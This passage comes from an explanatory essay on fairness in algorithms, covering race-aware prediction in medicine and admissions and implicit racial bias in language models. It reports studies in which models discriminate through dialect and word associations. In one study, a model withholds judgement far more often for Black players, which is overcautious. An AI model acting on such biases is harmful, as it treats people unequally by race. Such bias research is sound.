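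Obermeyer and colleagues reduced the bias by 84% without giving the algorithm anyone's race as an input, by retraining it to predict measures of health alongside cost or in place of it. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) cautions that the study covered a single algorithm at one academic medical centre, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other hospitals. But the cause of the bias, a label that understates one group's needs, could arise wherever people have had unequal access to what the label measures.

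### Race and the prediction of college grades

In the hospital case, race data revealed the problem, but the model still did not use race as an input. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, go further and argue that developers should include race in the prediction itself. They argue that a preference for fairness should affect how a decision-maker uses a prediction, for instance by setting a different threshold for each group, but should not change how she estimates it.

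They tested this on a US survey that followed students from eighth grade into their twenties. The sample was 4,274 white and 469 Black students who had attended a four-year college. Each model used high-school results to predict who would earn a college grade average below 2.75, and the researchers simulated admissions from its rankings. A college could rank Black and white applicants separately and decide how many to admit from each list.

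If the college held the share of admitted students with low grades at 14%, Black students would make up 7% of the class under a race-blind model and 19% under a race-aware one. Under a third model, which first removed the average differences between the two groups' high-school results, they would make up 11%. The race-aware model did better because high-school results related to college grades differently for Black and white students. The race-blind model could fit only one relationship for both groups, so it ranked some Black applicants among the most likely to struggle whom the race-aware model correctly ranked among the least likely.

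Using group membership made the hiring model less fair because that model was predicting recruiters' biased decisions. The college model predicted grades that students earned after admission. Grades can be biased too, and 469 students is a small sample, but grades do not simply record what an admissions officer thought of an applicant's race. The college also ranked the groups separately, which is a constraint. Kleinberg and colleagues' result therefore supports using race in a prediction when the predicted outcome is trustworthy and somebody has decided how to use the scores.

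### Training with the group and then hiding it

Many fairness methods use group membership during training, usually to penalise unequal results, and then withhold it from the finished model. The aim is to get the benefits of awareness without treating anyone differently by group. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, object that the finished model can equalise results between groups only by favouring features that correlate with membership in one of them.

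A simulation of 2,000 job applicants illustrates this. The men average 11 years of work experience and the women 5. The women also tend to have longer hair, but past employers hired on experience alone. An ordinary model trained on these records hired women at 26% of the rate for men. Training it to hire men and women at equal rates raised this to 105%, but the model did this by favoring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience and accepted long-haired men who would otherwise have been rejected.

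No real employer would knowingly use hair length, but Lipton and colleagues found the same pattern in data on about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science. The university had admitted men and women at nearly equal rates, so they simulated bias by changing a quarter of the women's admissions to rejections. They then trained a blind model to counteract this bias. The correction moved 43 applicants from admission to rejection, including 5 women, all with records that looked more like those of male applicants.

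Separate cutoffs avoid this, and Lipton and colleagues prove that such cutoffs are the most accurate way to reach any given ratio between the groups' selection rates. The way to narrow a gap with the least loss of accuracy is to accept the people from the disadvantaged group who fell just short and reject the people from the other group who barely passed, which amounts to moving each group's cutoff. Within each group, stronger applicants still come before weaker ones. The university could also move only the disadvantaged group's cutoff, so that no woman would lose her place because of a correction meant to help women.

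In the admissions data, the blind method raised women's admission rate from 71.4% of men's to at most 77.6%. Separate cutoffs raised it to 78.3% with the same accuracy, and to nearly 100% with a further accuracy loss of less than 1%. On a dataset of credit-card defaults, the blind method lowered accuracy from 0.82 to 0.74 and slightly worsened the ratio, from 88% to 85%. Separate cutoffs achieved equal rates at the same accuracy.

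The proof covers only overall selection rates, not equal opportunity. It also assumes that the developer knows everyone's true probability of success, and it measures accuracy against records that may be biased. The example of the firm that repaired its hiring records shows that a blind model is sometimes enough. Once the labels were right, there was no gap to close, and proxies would not have helped the model predict them.

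### Equal decisions from unequal representations

Lipton and colleagues also argued that if the remaining features fully reveal the group, a powerful enough model trained for equal results can reconstruct the group and treat people accordingly. Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, tested whether neural networks do this in practice. They trained image classifiers on photographs of celebrities to recognise traits such as smiling, and penalised any difference between groups, such as a gap between the shares of men and women labelled as smiling. Once trained, the networks received only the photograph.

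For each of 72 combinations of a trait to predict and an attribute to protect, the researchers trained 12 networks with penalties of different strengths. They then trained a simple probe to recover the protected attribute from each network's last internal layer. In 71 of the 72 combinations, a stronger penalty tended to make the attribute easier to recover, and the trend was statistically significant in 62. When the task was to predict whether someone was "attractive" and the protected attribute was gender, the probe's accuracy rose by more than eight percentage points, to 98%.

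The reason is fairly simple. If a network gives women lower scores than men and training penalises the gap, one way to close it is to add something to every woman's score. To do that, the network has to distinguish women from men. Lohaus and colleagues built a network that did this openly, with one output *f* for the task and another, *g*, for gender. They combined the two into a single score:

F(x) = f(x) + a₁g(x) + a₂

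The researchers chose the numbers a₁ and a₂ to equalise the groups while losing as little accuracy as possible. On some tasks, the combined network made nearly the same decisions as the networks trained with a penalty. The researchers could also identify individuals who would have received a positive decision if they had looked like the other gender.

Training for equal decisions therefore made the group easier to detect inside the network, which is the opposite of what the erasure tested by Parikh and colleagues did. The network may be using gender to reduce a disparity, which is another reason not to treat a successful probe as evidence of unfairness.

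Gender is unusually easy to infer from photographs, since it is visible in most of them. In Lipton and colleagues' admissions data, a model inferred applicants' gender only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.59. A blind model cannot reconstruct the group well from such data, so it gives the benefit to people who merely resemble the group's members.

### What US law allows

Separate cutoffs may be the most accurate remedy, but US employers cannot use them. Lohaus and colleagues note that a 1991 amendment to Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination, bans different cutoff scores on employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, even for affirmative action. In 2023, the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina, so a US college could no longer admit students the way Kleinberg and colleagues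 simulated. The April 2026 restrictions on special-purpose credit programmes similarly limit lenders.

The law on training is less clear. Defenders of blind models trained with group data can point to *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 case about a promotion exam for firefighters in New Haven. The city threw out the results because almost no Black candidates had scored high enough for promotion. The Supreme Court ruled against the city, but also said that an employer may consider, before anyone takes a test, how to make it fair to all groups. Training a model for equal results and then applying it to everyone without regard to group looks like designing a fair test in advance.

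Lohaus and colleagues disagree, arguing that a network that infers gender and adjusts its scores accordingly treats people differently by gender, whether or not anyone supplied that information. They say such networks are probably unlawful in many US settings, but that European law gives organisations more freedom to correct indirect discrimination. Lipton and colleagues argue that if the law permits only blind models, a developer who wants equal results has a reason to add features that predict people's group but have little to do with the job.

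Using a protected attribute for auditing is legally safer, since US lenders may still ask about race to test their own compliance. An organisation that finds a disparity can look for a remedy that applies the same rule to everyone. Obermeyer and colleagues found one when they predicted health instead of cost. The hiring firm could similarly train its model on job performance instead of correcting the recruiters' decisions for one group.

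### Fair results without the attribute

Some methods aim for fairness between groups without using the attribute even in training. One of these, adversarially reweighted learning, trains a second model to find the kinds of people for whom the first makes many mistakes. The first model's training then gives those people more weight. If the mistakes are concentrated among women, this may reduce them even though neither model is given anyone's sex.

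Ghosh and colleagues compared 14 classifiers on four datasets, covering health insurance, employment, law-school admission and hospital readmission. On three of the four, adversarially reweighted learning, which does not use sex, was about as fair to men and women as methods that used it in training, with comparable accuracy. The researchers found no obvious proxies for sex in the data. The two least fair classifiers were fairness methods that used each person's sex both in training and when making predictions, so using a protected attribute with a fairness constraint can still fail if the method is poor or suits the data badly.

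This is a real objection to the claim that a fair model must use the protected attribute, but a weaker one to the claim that auditing requires it. The same blind method failed to equalise the odds on the employment data, and Ghosh and colleagues add that a method that does well in testing may get worse after deployment if the population changes. As with Höltgen and Oliver's blind models, an organisation needs demographic data to notice either problem. The comparison covered only sex, recorded as two categories, and one measure of fairness.

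### When a race term does harm

Medical formulas have openly used race for decades, and not always to patients' benefit. Doctors use the level of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. In the studies behind the older formulas, Black participants had higher creatinine on average than other participants with the same kidney function. A standard formula from 2009 therefore multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients.

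Adjusting the estimate for race could delay a Black patient's transplant. In the United States, adults can start to build up waiting time for a kidney when their estimated kidney function falls to 20 or below. A white patient whose creatinine, age and sex gave an estimate of 18 qualified, but a Black patient with the same results had an estimate of 20.9 and did not. In 2021, a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a formula without race. The US transplant network later told hospitals to credit Black patients with the waiting time they had lost.

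Researchers had fitted the race term to measurements of kidney function, but it applied an average difference to every Black patient, including those whom it did not fit. *A Primer in Precision Nephrology* (2023) describes research that linked creatinine levels to African ancestry, and argues that self-reported race makes predictions for individual patients less precise. Race was a rough proxy for something else. But the new formula, which omits race, tends to underestimate kidney function slightly in Black patients and overestimate it in others. Doctors can reduce these errors by measuring cystatin C, another substance in the blood, whose level depends less on race.

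Other specialties have made similar changes. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* reports that Black patients with lung disease were disproportionately likely to go undiagnosed, and that in 2023 an American Thoracic Society panel decided that doctors should not consider race when interpreting lung-function tests.

Removing race can also hurt the patients it is supposed to help. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (2024) compared two versions of a colorectal cancer risk score, one with race and one without. A family history of cancer is an important sign of higher risk, but Black participants' family histories were less completely reported, so a blank entry was weaker evidence of low risk for them. The race-blind score underestimated their risk. Black participants made up 66.1% of the people it placed in the riskier half, compared with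 74.4% for the score that included race, which was also better calibrated.

The two race terms had opposite effects on access to care. The kidney formula made Black patients look healthier and could keep them off a waiting list, whereas the cancer score made them look more at risk and could get them screened. In both cases race stood in for something that doctors could have measured or recorded better. If clinics took equally complete family histories from everyone, there would be much less reason to include race in the cancer score.

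## Race blindness inside language models

The kidney formula and the cancer score received each patient's race as a separate input, so doctors could add it or take it out. A language model instead receives text, in which race may appear as a word, a name or a dialect, so its developers cannot delete race the way a bank deletes a column from its data. A language model is aware of race when it forms an internal representation of race as it processes the text. It can fail to do this even when the text contains the word "black", because it may treat the word as a colour.

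### Bias that direct questions miss

A model can respond to race in text that never mentions it. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave 12 language models tweets in African American English and in standardised American English, and asked what the writers were like. In one set, the two tweets in each pair had the same meaning, with "I be so happy" in one and "I am so happy" in the other, for example. The models' associations with the African American dialect were more negative than any stereotypes about Black people that researchers had recorded among Americans, including in the 1930s. The same models gave much more positive answers when asked directly about African Americans.

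The dialect also affected the models' decisions, acting as a proxy for race much as postcode did for the bank. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a piece of the defendant's writing, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote in African American English and 62.1% of the others. When the defendant was guilty of first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of those who wrote in African American English and 22.8% of the others.

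Training on human feedback, a common form of post-training, made the stereotypes that models gave when asked about African Americans more favourable, but not those evoked by African American English. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5, which had this training. Both models are now several generations old. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the stereotypes given when asked rose from 0.22 to 1.05. The favourability of those evoked by the dialect went from −1.15 to −1.03, which is not a significant difference.

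Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, found a similar gap with a test adapted from psychology. The model receives a list of words and writes "black" or "white" after each one. For a list of pleasant and unpleasant words, the score is:

bias = (share of the words paired with "white" that are pleasant) + (share of the words paired with "black" that are unpleasant) − 1

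On a standard benchmark, GPT-4 correctly answered that it had too little information on 98% of the ambiguous questions. But in one example of a word-association test, it paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant words with "black". It scored 1, which means that every answer fit the stereotype, while a score of 0 means no bias. Across eight aligned models, Bai and colleagues found biased associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health.

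Bai and colleagues also asked the models to make decisions, such as which of two candidates, one Black and one white, should apply for an executive job and which for a secretarial one. GPT-4 tended to recommend the white candidate for the executive job. When it did the word test and the decision in a single prompt, each one-point rise in its association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. They caution that they designed the decisions to mirror the word test, so the link may be weaker in ordinary use.

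### Reading "black" as a colour

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) looked inside a model for the cause of this gap. They wrote 9,232 prompts in pairs that were similar in length, wording and content. An implicit prompt might tell the model to write "black" or "white" after "walkman" and "grenade", using each colour word once. The paired explicit prompt would ask how far the model agrees that black is more related to one object and white to the other. Other pairs used words for guilt and innocence, or pleasant and unpleasant adjectives.

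An unbiased model should reject almost all of the explicit statements. On the implicit prompts, it should pair "black" with the negative word half the time, as it would by chance. Sun and colleagues compared the base and aligned versions of Meta's Llama 3 70B, which differ only in post-training.

| Responses biased against "black" | Base model | Aligned model | Unbiased model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit prompts | 49.6% | 8.1% | about 0% |
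| Implicit prompts | 64.1% | 91.4% | about 50% |

Alignment nearly eliminated the explicit bias but made the implicit bias much worse. Two variations on the implicit prompts suggested that, without a clear signal of race, the aligned model behaved as if "black" and "white" referred to colours. When told to consider the words purely as colours, the model scored 93.6%, almost the same as before. When names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced the colour words, its score fell to 38.5%, meaning that it paired the Black name with the negative word less than half the time.

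To check this directly, Sun and colleagues used activation patching, which means copying activations from one run of a model into another. They worked with the smaller Llama 3 8B and proceeded in three steps:

1. They ran the model on an implicit prompt and saved its activations for "black" and "white".
2. They gave it a new prompt, which asked whether a placeholder word referred to race or colour, and replaced the placeholder's activations with the saved ones.
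3. They measured how much this changed the probability of each answer, averaged over the layers from which they had taken the activations.

The race-blind score is the rise in the probability of "color" minus the rise in the probability of "race". A positive score means the activations carried more information about colour than about race, and a negative score means the reverse.

| Source of the activations | Base model | Aligned model |
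|---|---|---|
| Implicit prompts, "black" and "white" | −0.022 | 0.188 |
| The same, described as colours | −0.022 | 0.189 |
| Implicit prompts, names | −0.038 | −0.345 |
| Explicit prompts, "black" and "white" | −0.051 | 0.005 |

The base model represented both the racial and the colour meanings of the ambiguous words in every condition. The aligned model represented these words almost exactly as it did words explicitly described as colours, but it represented race strongly when given names. Post-training had therefore changed when the model represented race without removing its ability to do so. In a separate test, Sun and colleagues had the models describe their own activations in words. On implicit prompts, the aligned model produced 74% fewer descriptions related to race than the base model.

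### Putting race back in

If the bias comes from not representing race, making the model represent race should reduce it. This is the opposite of erasing group information from a model. Sun and colleagues saved the aligned 8B model's activations for "black" and "white" in the phrase "Race: black and white", then substituted them for its activations on the implicit prompts. The share of biased responses fell from 97.3% to 71.2%, and from 90% to 57.5% for weapons. The substitution worked best in the early layers and did little after layer 18, by which point the model may already have assigned the words a meaning.

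This removed slightly more than half of the excess over the unbiased level of 50%. Further training had a larger effect. Sun and colleagues trained the model on 431 examples in which an ambiguous question about black and white received an answer about race. When they adjusted only the early layers, implicit bias fell to 42.3%, slightly below the unbiased level. Explicit bias also fell, from 61.1% to 11.5%, so talking more about race did not make the model more openly racist. As a modest side effect, this version failed to give a clear answer 3.7% of the time, compared with 0.7% before. Adjusting all the layers raised this to 16.8%.

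However, the training examples taught the model to talk about discrimination as well as to recognize that "black" can refer to race. One answer, for example, said that Black and white employees often experience workplace policies differently because of uneven enforcement and corporate bias. Training on such answers could have reduced the model's bias whether or not it had previously overlooked race. Substituting activations tests the idea more cleanly, and it had a smaller effect.

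### The missing safeguard

Sun and colleagues hypothesize that when an aligned model represents race, it activates safeguards learned in post-training that suppress the stereotype, and that these safeguards stay inactive when the model interprets "black" as a colour. Their experiments show that the representation of race affects the answers, but do not identify a safeguard inside the model or show that representing race activates one.

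A simpler explanation is that the model takes the words as colours. English speakers use "black" for evil and mourning and "white" for purity, so such a model might pair "black" with "terrible" for reasons that have little to do with Black people. Names do not have these colour associations. Replacing the colour meaning with the racial one would then lower the score even in a model with no safeguards. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly interpret it as racial, whatever its source. That is a reasonable way to judge how an answer might affect a reader, but it makes the score poor evidence of which explanation is right.

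The smaller model's results also fit the hypothesis poorly. Llama 3 8B gave biased responses to 61.1% of the explicit prompts even after alignment, compared with 8.1% for the 70B model. Sun and colleagues ran their patching and interventions on the 8B model, whose safeguards evidently did not work well even when the question was openly about race.

Bai and colleagues' hiring test raises a similar problem, because GPT-4 favoured the white candidate even though the prompt stated both candidates' races. It may have failed to detect that its recommendation was discriminatory. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to review its own answers, it largely failed to identify the bias. They also say that a model with no measurable associations might not be desirable, since it could be "race-blind" and unable to detect stereotypes.

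*Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (Pan, Raj and colleagues, 2026) tries to strengthen a model's knowledge of bias. The researchers asked three small models yes-or-no questions, such as whether it is racial bias to believe that one race is better at solving problems. They found the individual units, or neurons, that contributed most to the correct answers and amplified them while the model did other tasks. Forty-five questions were enough to find useful neurons. On benchmarks covering race, gender and religion, the method had the best average rank against seven others, most of which try to suppress biased behaviour, and it largely preserved the models' reasoning ability. This result independently supports building on what a model knows about bias, but it does not show that ignorance of race caused the bias.

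### Tests on newer models

Later studies have found the gap between explicit and implicit bias in models from several other companies, but it is not universal. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) reports little explicit but significant implicit stereotyping in every model tested, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 model. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026), which indicates people's groups through associated characteristics, found much less stereotyping in three closed models than in models with downloadable weights. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest bias score, at 0.39.

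Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which might let them detect that a question is about race. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, ran Bai and colleagues' word test on 15 stereotypes, with and without reasoning.

| Model family | Bias without reasoning | Bias with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
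| GPT | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Reasoning greatly reduced the bias in Claude Opus 4.1. The GPT figures compare two models, GPT-4.1 and o3, so reasoning may not explain all of the difference. The bias in Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 hardly changed.

The pattern across topics fits Sun and colleagues' hypothesis fairly well. Reasoning helped most with associations between race and guilt, which are widely known to be harmful, and least with skin tone, where words like "dark" and "light" have many innocent meanings. It didn't reduce the associations of non-social words, such as the negative ones of "cause". This suggests that reasoning draws on something the models have learned about stereotypes in particular. But the study measured only answers, so it cannot show whether the models represented skin-tone words as colours.

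Evidence from medicine is less favourable. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (Jia, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with groups such as "Caucasian patients" and "African American patients", which clearly refer to race rather than colour. The average bias across four race tests, one of them on skin tone, was still 0.61. Reasoning did not significantly reduce bias in the DeepSeek models compared. A clear reference to race was evidently not enough to prevent stereotyping in these models.

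### When recognising race makes things worse

Even if recognising race activates a learned safeguard, the safeguard may be a bad one. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) had models play a game in which they guessed which of two urns a coloured chip came from. Another player reported the colour of a second chip, and the model estimated how reliable that player was. A reliability of 0.5 makes the report worthless, because it is as likely to be false as true. The reports were true 80% of the time, though the models were not given this figure, and the researchers varied only the description of the player.

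OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, set to reason at length, chose exactly 0.5 for 46% of the players described as Black and 9% of those described as white. It often explained that it had no record of the player's honesty or that it was not taking race into account. When it did assess the players, it gave Black players slightly more credit, with an average reliability of 0.85 compared with 0.81. The averages over all players were:

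Black players: 0.54 × 0.85 + 0.46 × 0.5 ≈ 0.69

White players: 0.91 × 0.81 + 0.09 × 0.5 ≈ 0.78

The model discarded far more of the information about Black players than about other players, but an auditor who left out the cases where it gave no judgement would conclude that it slightly favoured Black players.

The response also seemed to depend on particular words. When the model declined to assess a player described as "Black", it mentioned identity in 65% of cases. In Spanish, the models mentioned identity in 70% of the cases where they declined to assess someone described as *afrodescendiente*, but never for *negro*. A safeguard tied to vocabulary could miss a person's race or overreact to it, depending on the word used.

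Telling Luna to treat the description as irrelevant made it decline to assess most players of every kind. It worked better to score the models' estimates over 12 rounds and show them after each round whether the report had been true. By the last rounds, the gap in trust between Black and white players was below 0.02 in four of the five model configurations that Arnold and colleagues tested. As in the audit of the health algorithm, an independent measure of the truth made the correction possible.

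Not every model had this problem. Claude Opus 5 assessed every player and trusted Black players slightly more than white players, while GPT-5.6 Terra declined to assess white players somewhat more often than Black players. The effect of recognising race therefore depends on how post-training shapes the model's response to it.

### When equal treatment is the mistake

The correct answer sometimes differs between groups, so a model that is fair in the sense used so far, giving the same answer for each group, can be wrong. For example, a model is wrong if it says the US military draft has applied equally to men and women, because it has applied only to men. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan et al., 2025) calls the ability to recognise such cases difference awareness. The researchers tested ten models on a benchmark they built of 16,000 questions, some about facts and others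 about values. They found that difference awareness is a distinct dimension of fairness, and that existing methods for reducing bias may reduce it.

A model might fail these questions because it does not know that the groups differ, or because it knows but defaults to equal treatment. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues for the second explanation. In its method, a model first decides whether a question calls for equal or different treatment, then answers it. The paper tested this method on ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, using four sets of questions about values. In 28 of 40 comparisons, the method recognised cases for different treatment better than four other prompting methods.

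They also searched seven of the models for neurons associated with each kind of treatment. Switching off the different-treatment neurons lowered the models' scores on the relevant questions by 17% on average. When the models answered normally, the equal-treatment neurons were more active than the different-treatment neurons in over 70% of scenarios for six of the seven models. This resembles Sun and colleagues' finding about names, where a model also had a relevant concept that it did not use by default.

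The two-step method often replaced one shortcut with another. Half of the questions in each set called for different treatment, but GPT-5.6 Luna chose that label 97% of the time on the affirmative action set and only 11% of the time on another. Giving models the correct label in the first step also made little difference to their final answers on two of the four sets.

These answers can also come from a different principle of fairness, which makes it hard to call them mistakes. One question is whether there should be an effort to increase the share of Black or white Americans among college teachers. The benchmark's answer is yes for Black Americans, because they are underrepresented. A model with accurate figures could still answer no, as many people would.

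## The argument applied to harmful moral perspectives

The findings on race suggest a more general argument. Sun and colleagues suspect that suppressing sensitive concepts can weaken a model's ability to detect bias, although the further tests they propose concern other social biases, such as those about gender. For harmful moral perspectives, the argument has four premises:

1. Deleting explicit statements of a harmful perspective from the training data does not hide it, because other text encodes it.
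2. A model that lacks the concept cannot recognise the perspective in disguise, or notice its own drift towards it.
3. A model that represents the perspective distinctly can detect and suppress it.
4. Representing the perspective does not make the model much more likely to act on it.

Developers should therefore let the model learn the perspective and then correct for it.

### Where the premises come from

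The first three steps of the argument appear in published work on other subjects. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) raises the first for dangerous facts, which a model might piece together from hints in the documents that remain after censorship. In *Unlocking the Wisdom of Large Language Models*, Chang (2024) argues the second in general terms, saying that a model without "negative" data may fail to distinguish the classes.

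Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue for the second and third about toxic language. They write that people often say toxic things because they are unaware of the many ways something can be toxic. Since post-training rarely removes a model's knowledge of toxicity, they ask why developers should not strengthen that knowledge to give the model "better self-awareness" when it writes something toxic. Sun and colleagues reason similarly about race.

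Premise 4 and the extension of the other three premises to moral perspectives are reconstructions. Li and colleagues do not need premise 4, because they accept that a base model trained on more toxic text will produce more of it, and they rely on later correction.

Premises 1 and 2 are also in tension. If other text encodes the perspective thoroughly, a model trained on filtered data will learn it anyway, and so won't be the ignorant model that premise 2 describes. The blind hiring model shows how both premises could be true, because it learned the recruiters' discrimination without any record of applicants' groups. Similarly, a language model might absorb a racist's associations from filtered text without forming a distinct concept of his outlook. The argument holds only if the model learns enough to be influenced by the outlook but too little to recognise that influence.

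### How the parts match

| Part | In lending | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute | The applicant's race | A racist's outlook. **No clean counterpart:** race belongs to the person judged, and an outlook to a judge |
| Proxy | Postcode | Text that carries the outlook without stating it, such as a euphemism |
| Blind model | A model that never receives race | A model trained on filtered text, which may still convey the outlook |
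| Audit | Comparing approval rates among people who would repay | Comparing the model's answers on matched cases. **No clean counterpart** to repayment records |
| Constraint | Equal approval rates among people who would repay | Post-training against acting on the outlook. **No clean counterpart:** there is no agreed equation to satisfy |

The proxy row is the closest match, and it may even favour the argument. A postcode reveals race by accident and does not change when a lender starts looking for proxies, but people who want to hide an outlook can change their wording. Roblox (2025), which runs a gaming platform popular with children, reports that predators often use coded language on purpose, and that it has to keep updating its detection systems as predators find new ways around them. A fixed list of forbidden words is therefore likely to work less well over time.

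### What filters leave behind

In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) measured what word-list filters miss by using GPT-4 Omni to label three million web pages as safe, toxic or topical. Toxic pages promote something harmful, and topical pages discuss it, as a history of race riots does. A third of the pages came from Common Crawl, a largely unfiltered copy of the web. The rest came from C4 and FineWeb, two training datasets whose makers had removed pages containing certain sexual and hateful words.

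| Share of pages | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, sexual | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Toxic, hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Topical, hate and violence | 1.2% | 2.8% | 3.5% |

Toxic sexual content was much rarer in the filtered datasets, but the share of hateful pages was slightly higher. That increase means little, because C4 and FineWeb also leave out many shopping sites, which raises the share of everything else. GPT-4 Omni also found only 61% of the hateful pages in a test set labelled by experts.

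The topical pages matter more for premise 1 than the hateful ones, which they outnumber by about ten to one in the filtered datasets. Even a perfect filter for hate would leave the histories, court reports and criticism that describe how hateful people think. A model could learn a good deal about a racist's reasoning from these without being trained on any racist pamphlets.

Filters can also remove the wrong text. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four pretraining filters on sentences from Common Crawl. Among the sentences that at least one filter caught, a list of sexual words caught 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people, compared with 48.5% of those mentioning people described as cisgender. All four filters passed 2,948 sentences that MD-Judge, a model that checks text for harm, classed as toxic or demeaning to a group. A developer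 who used such filters could remove what a despised group writes about itself while keeping some text that expresses contempt for the group.

The figure of 2,948 may be too high. Two student annotators reviewed 500 sentences and would have kept 91.3% of what MD-Judge and two similar models flagged. However, the researchers had picked many of the sentences because the systems disagreed on them.

*Connecting the Dots* tests whether a model can reconstruct something that no document states. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 on the distances between an unnamed city and other cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer questions about its food. In another task, GPT-3.5 received only the inputs and outputs of a mathematical function, and could often write down the function.

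A moral outlook is more like the function than the city, because it is a rule that connects people and situations to verdicts. A model might infer that rule from many verdicts, such as a loan officer's decisions, even if the officer never explained them. But the method was unreliable, and GPT-3.5 failed to learn some of the functions. Arithmetic is also much tidier than a moral outlook, so the experiment makes premise 1 plausible but doesn't establish it.

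Filtering can still help. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) found that dropping every toxic sentence significantly reduced bias in small models. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtering worked well against knowledge of biological threats, but cites weaker results for toxicity. Premise 1 may therefore be truer of outlooks than of specialised facts, which appear in fewer documents.

### A groomer's friendly message

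A man on a gaming platform might ask a child, "How old are you? Where are you from?" Such questions would not necessarily raise suspicion on their own, according to The Republic's *Roblox rolls out open-source AI system to protect kids from predators*. Offenders interviewed for *Understanding and Deterring Online Child Grooming* described starting with small talk. One said it felt like a friendship but also described trying to gain the girl's trust.

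Deleting every explicit description of abuse from a model's training data would leave millions of messages like these, most of them innocent. This supports premise 1 only in part, because the messages do not reveal the groomer's purpose unless the model also has information about what they lead to. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) grouped messages into conversations of 50 lines before classifying them, because the same message can be harmless in one conversation and part of grooming in another.

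Premise 2 is more plausible here, because a model without the concept of grooming has no basis for connecting a question about age with a later request for secrecy. But training on examples of grooming is not enough to teach the concept. Bihani, Ringenberg and Rayz (2025), in *Evaluating Language Models on Grooming Risk Estimation Using Fuzzy Theory*, trained SBERT, a small and fairly old language model, on real grooming conversations. The model predicted how many of twelve tactics, such as compliments and requests for secrecy, appeared in three consecutive messages. In conversations with real victims, its typical error was about one tactic in the lowest-risk passages and three in the highest-risk ones.

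Many of the worst errors involved messages that seemed innocent and contained no sexual language. Bihani and colleagues conclude that SBERT had learned surface associations between words. Three messages may also have been too few for anyone to see the pattern, and models often underestimate rare, extreme cases. The result still counts against a careless reading of premise 3, since SBERT had been exposed to plenty of grooming but did not represent it well enough to detect it.

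A system can probably detect grooming by representing a groomer's perspective, without simulating it. Roblox's detector, Sentinel, compares chats with a collection of harmless messages and a collection of confirmed cases of child endangerment, according to FIPA's *Roblox rolls out open source AI system to protect kids from*. It can do this without writing a groomer's next message. Its early warnings helped Roblox submit about 1,200 reports to a US child-protection organisation in the first half of 2025. Simulation could help create training examples, which Roblox says are rare, but it would also produce a system that can write grooming messages.

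The groomer is in one respect an easier case than the racist, because a model can detect him mostly from facts about his tactics, without understanding how he justifies them to himself.

### Euphemism and selective statistics

A newspaper reports that people from group B committed 60 of a city's 100 burglaries last year. It does not mention that group B makes up 60% of the population. The report contains no slur or false statement, so a filter for either would keep it. A model trained on many such reports could learn to associate group B with crime.

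A model with no concept of contempt could still notice that the population figure is missing, which requires only some knowledge of statistics. It could also compare reports about different groups and find that the omissions always hurt group B, much as an auditor compares approval rates. Premise 2 is therefore too strong if it means that an ignorant model would notice nothing. But the model could not recognise the omissions as hostile or predict what form the hostility would take next.

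Knowing how a hostile writer would select figures helps distinguish hostility from carelessness. Suppose a writer has ten accurate figures about group B, five flattering and five unflattering, and quotes four, all unflattering. A writer who picked four at random would do this once in 42 times (5/10 × 4/9 × 3/8 × 2/7 = 1/42), and a hostile writer would do it every time. If one writer in a hundred is hostile and the rest pick at random, the article raises the probability that this writer is hostile from 1% to about 30%. A second such article by the same writer, based on ten different figures, raises it to about 95%.

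When a language model reasons this way, representing a harmful perspective is hard to separate from simulating it. The model writes from the probabilities it assigns, so if it can accurately estimate how likely a hostile writer is to produce a passage, it can also produce such passages itself. A separate classifier could avoid this by learning from labelled articles, but it would need good examples of each new euphemism.

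People may also disagree about whether a passage expresses contempt. One sentence in Stranisci and colleagues' data accused the Democratic Party of "using the guise of asylum" to bring in foreigners and win votes. All four filters passed it, but all three harm-detection models flagged it. The annotators wanted to keep it as a political viewpoint.

### A historian of persecution

A historian who asks a model why ordinary people joined in persecuting their neighbours is studying the harmful perspective itself. A filter that removes every page about persecution would remove her work along with the propaganda she studies. Mendu and colleagues' taxonomy would class her work as topical and keep it, but their classifiers had difficulty making this distinction. Most of the false alarms from HarmFormer, a small model they trained to filter web pages, were pages that reported hateful statements without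 endorsing them.

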